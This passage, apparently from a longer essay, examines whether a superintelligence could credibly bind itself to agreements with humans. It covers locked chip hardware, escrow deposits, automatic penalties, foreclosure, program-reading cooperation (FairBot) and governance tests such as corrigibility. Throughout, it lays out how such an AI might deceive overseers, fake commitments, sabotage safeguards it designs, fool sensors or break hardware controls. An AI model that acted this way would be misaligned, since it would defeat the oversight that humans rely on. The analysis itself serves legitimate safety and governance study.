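This method works because the builders are roughly equal. Humans working with a superintelligence could not tell whether it had biased the design, and an arbitrator that humans built alone would be weaker than the AI it judged. If they built a stronger one, they would need a way to restrain it too. Hobbes made the same objection to placing a judge above the sovereign.

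### Hardware that its owner cannot unlock

An enforcer could be a piece of hardware rather than a mind. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a security system to the chips that train and run AI. A tamper-proof case would hold the AI chip and a second processor, the guarantee processor, placed between the chip and the outside world. If anyone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also permanently disable the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

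The guarantee processor could issue signed receipts for the work a chip had done. These could also show that something had not happened. For example, if a data centre could do 100 units of computing in a month, and its receipts for permitted work that month added up to 100, the owner had no capacity left for a secret training run.

The processor could also enforce rules. Petrie and colleagues describe a "binding commitment", in which the owner accepts a rule that he can't remove for a set period and others can verify that it is in force. Depending on the design, either the owner or a group of states could hold the power to change the rules. The chips could also stop working unless they received an update every few months. Anyone who wanted to keep using them would then need the rule-setters' continued cooperation, as William III needed Parliament to renew his customs revenue.

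In April 2025 Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of this was feasible, but said that strong physical security and good verification methods could take several years. Early versions might have to rely on locks, seals and cameras. Patell and Guest repeated the estimate in February 2026. The most ambitious version would also limit which rules people could set in future. Petrie and colleagues thought this probably infeasible for early devices, and saw little guarantee that the people setting the rules would choose to limit themselves.

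Even a perfect device would show only what a chip computed. If an AI searched for flaws in a computer system, the device would not show whether the AI meant to repair or exploit them. A country that could make chips could also leave an agreement by producing chips without the device.

According to Petrie and colleagues, such an agreement should hold if a state that broke it would have at most a 75 per cent chance of winning the race that followed, the race carried at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and winning was worth at most about 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement. As a rough calculation, if keeping the agreement is worth 1, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing, breaking it is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about the same as keeping it. A superintelligence without a rival would be almost certain to win, so breaking the agreement would be worth about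 1.35 to it, even with the same risk of catastrophe.

A superintelligence might also make its own chips, break into the case or persuade the rule-setters to sign an update. Petrie and colleagues want the devices to withstand attacks by states, and a superintelligence would be more capable than any state. The main advantage of this hardware is that humans could design and inspect it before the AI existed. It therefore seems most promising for controlling AIs that are not yet superintelligent and for delaying superintelligence.

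### Deposits, automatic penalties and foreclosure

Patell and Guest propose three further devices for the United States, which they describe as speculative. Under an escrow arrangement, the country would deposit assets with a third party and lose them if it broke its word. A country planning aggression could wait until it got the assets back, so the deposit might have to be permanent. Keeping AI chips abroad is attractive partly because the owner could go on using them remotely even if they were never returned.

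The deposit also has to remain valuable to a country that AI has made much richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing it as the economy grows, or using things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. The owner might try to take the assets back by force, but the holder could destroy them as soon as it saw an attack elsewhere, so the owner would have to strike both places at once.

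A superintelligence could deposit computing power with humans in the same way. Suppose it would gain 100 by breaking its promise and has an even chance of recovering its deposit by force. The deposit would have to be worth more than 200 to deter it. If the chance of recovery were 90 per cent, the deposit would have to be worth more than 1,000, and the superintelligence might not own that much.

Automatic degradation would destroy or lock valuable assets as soon as sensors detected a forbidden act. A detected first strike might, for example, cut the power to military data centres. The punishment would not depend on anyone being willing to carry it out. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar provision. If a party reported serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

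Whether this works then depends on the trigger. Leskelä recalls that the Soviet Union is thought to have built systems that could launch a nuclear retaliation on sensor readings alone, and that unusual weather and other surprises have led to near-launches. An override would protect against false alarms, but a superintelligence that wanted to break its promise might be able to use the override, fool the sensors or disconnect them.

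A foreclosure guarantee would make the forbidden act impossible or nearly so. Weapons might be designed to fire only in response to an attack, or to shut down if they crossed a border. Patell and Guest think the border rule would be easier to enforce because it depends only on the weapon's location, while the other rule requires judging whether an attack has taken place. Developers might also build AIs that lacked certain dangerous abilities, or that reliably refused to use them.

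Other countries would have to confirm that the known AIs had these limits and that no secret AIs existed. Even then, somebody might turn an AI's harmless-looking discoveries into weapons. A superintelligence would be an even harder case because it could design new weapons after destroying its old ones, whereas Caesar could not recover what was in the letters he burned. To lose that ability permanently, it might have to give up much of what made it superintelligent.

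| Device | What it would bind | Who could undo it | What humans would have to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goals | The AI's later versions | The AI itself | What its goals are and whether successors inherit them |
| Division into agents | Any agent acting alone | The agents together | Whether their aims differ and whether they coordinate secretly |
| A separate AI as enforcer | The AI's actions | Whoever controls the enforcer, or the AI if it is stronger | The enforcer's aims and ability |
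| Locked hardware | Computing on those chips | The rule-setters, or anyone who defeats the case or makes other chips | The chips, and that no others are in use |
| Escrow | The deposited assets | An AI able to retake them | Whether the holder could keep or destroy them |
| Automatic degradation | Assets linked to the trigger | Anyone able to fool or disconnect it | The sensors and the link to the assets |
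| Foreclosure | A particular ability | An AI able to rebuild it | That the ability is gone and no hidden system has it |

### A real binding or a convincing imitation

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a deal with a young AI would fail even if the AI could bind itself. They imagine an AI whose developers know that a reckless competitor is two months from building a superintelligence that would kill everyone and destroy the young AI. The AI and its developers both want a deal, and the AI says it has made a binding commitment to treat humans well once it matures. The developers would hear the same words whether the AI was telling the truth, lying, or mistaken about what it will later want.

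Yudkowsky and Soares compare making a deal with an AI to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. If the buyer can't tell them apart, he should pay only if he thinks the car is more than 80 per cent likely to work. If half the cars on sale are broken, he should refuse, and the honest dealers lose their sales too. Some dealers may also sell good cars to mechanics and broken ones to everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to do the same and keep its deals only with those who can tell whether it will.

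The AI could offer tools for reading its mind, but humans would have no way to tell whether the tools worked. A weak AI might be wrong about how it would think once it matured, and a strong one might be clever enough to deceive humans. The AI could offer to design safeguards, but if it could design good ones, it could also leave itself a way round them. Humans would therefore have as much reason to doubt any proof from the AI as to doubt the promise it supports.

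The doubt can also apply to devices that humans design. Petrie and colleagues imagine AIs writing the software that checks what chips have done, while other AIs use at least as much computing power to examine that software. This might catch honest mistakes, but it would catch sabotage only if some of the examining AIs were able to spot it and willing to report it.

People can sometimes check work they could not have done themselves. For example, a simple program can check each step of a long mathematical proof without trusting its author. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody knows of a provable theorem about an AI acting in an unpredictable world that would mean the AI will be good for everyone. Their objection therefore applies most strongly to claims about what an AI will later choose. Narrower claims, such as how much computing a chip has done, are easier to check.

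In their view, it would help if humans could examine a young AI and work out how the resulting superintelligence would decide. Humans could then refuse to release any AI that would later break its word, which would give an AI that wanted to be released a reason to keep its word. Humans would have to be willing to refuse, because if they would have released the AI anyway, the superintelligence would later see that its promise had made no difference.

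### Programs that can read each other

Two superintelligences might be able to read each other well enough to make such a deal. Researchers have studied this possibility using the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate with the other or betray them, called defecting. Salib and Goldstein see the same dilemma between humans and AIs.

Suppose each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes a simple program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Adding even an irrelevant comment to one of two copies makes the other defect.

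*FairBot*, a program described in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), is less fragile. It looks for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, since each is waiting for proof about the other. A result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem shows that they are not. The argument, which *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out, runs as follows:

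1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. FairBot's code makes it cooperate if it finds a proof of P. The logical system it uses can therefore prove that if P has a proof, P is true.
3. Löb's theorem says that a system able to prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
4. So P has a proof, and the two FairBots cooperate.

If its logic is sound, FairBot will not cooperate with a program that defects against it, so neither player needs a court or a future penalty to deter cheating. FairBot also cooperates with FairBots written in other programming languages.

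Humans can't use this method because they can't prove how a superintelligence will act. A person who followed FairBot's rule would find no proof and refuse the deal. Even an AI that could read humans perfectly would not help much. It would have reason to cooperate only if their choice depended on what it was really going to do, and they can respond only to how it appears. They would also be judging a young AI, while a later and very different one would have to keep the promise.

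Even superintelligences might find it hard to check whether one of them has bound itself. Leskelä notes that early writing on AI safety often assumed that advanced AIs would have compact, readable designs, whereas current methods produce large and opaque ones. Two AIs with very different training might understand each other less well than two humans do.

### If the AI were honest

Suppose humans had somehow built an AI that sincerely tried to respect its limits. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether political theory could accept a limited governing role for such a superintelligence. It might, for example, check whether countries were complying with a treaty. Elected governments would keep all other powers, could override or dissolve the arrangement, and would have to renew its mandate regularly. The paper applies six tests and finds that the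 arrangement fails four of them for structural reasons, which would remain however humans built it:

- **Legitimacy.** Citizens should be able to judge the reasons for the decisions that govern them. They could not do so if the AI's reasoning was beyond human understanding, even if they could inspect every step.
- **Non-domination.** The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone is able to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if he never does. A superintelligence would have this power simply because it was so much more capable.
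- **Subsidiarity.** Decisions should belong to the lowest level of government that can handle them. An AI that did everything better would gain new tasks through ordinary votes, in crises and wherever its duties overlapped with others'.
- **Resilience.** If a single AI did the work and failed, the failure could spread through everything that depended on it.

Rost thinks institutional design might repair the last two, with independent reviewers policing the mandate and several AIs checking each other. The first two would need new political theory. The other tests, accountability and corrigibility (whether humans can correct the AI or shut it down), depend on technical progress that may not come.

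The paper also finds that checks which normally work separately would fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still see whether it has met its inflation target, and the government can eventually appoint someone else to run it. With a superintelligence, all of these checks would depend on overseers being able to judge its work, which they could not do.

One objection is that an AI beyond human understanding was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory. Rost answers that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests. This shows that the tests can tell institutions apart, but not that they are the right tests for a superintelligence. People might prefer to judge the AI by whether life improved under it. Rost considers this the best argument in the AI's favour, but doubts that people could judge this independently, because the AI would understand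 the measures of success better than they did and could influence those measures.

Corrigibility is the test closest to self-binding, because it concerns why an AI would accept limits it could escape. The AI might want to accept them, or its design might make escape impossible, but nobody has yet shown how to achieve either in a superintelligence. Rost leaves open the possibility that a superintelligence would accept correction because it valued human trust. The paper's historical comparison is the Roman dictator, who held emergency powers for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned at once, but other Romans expected him to leave and could have punished him for staying.
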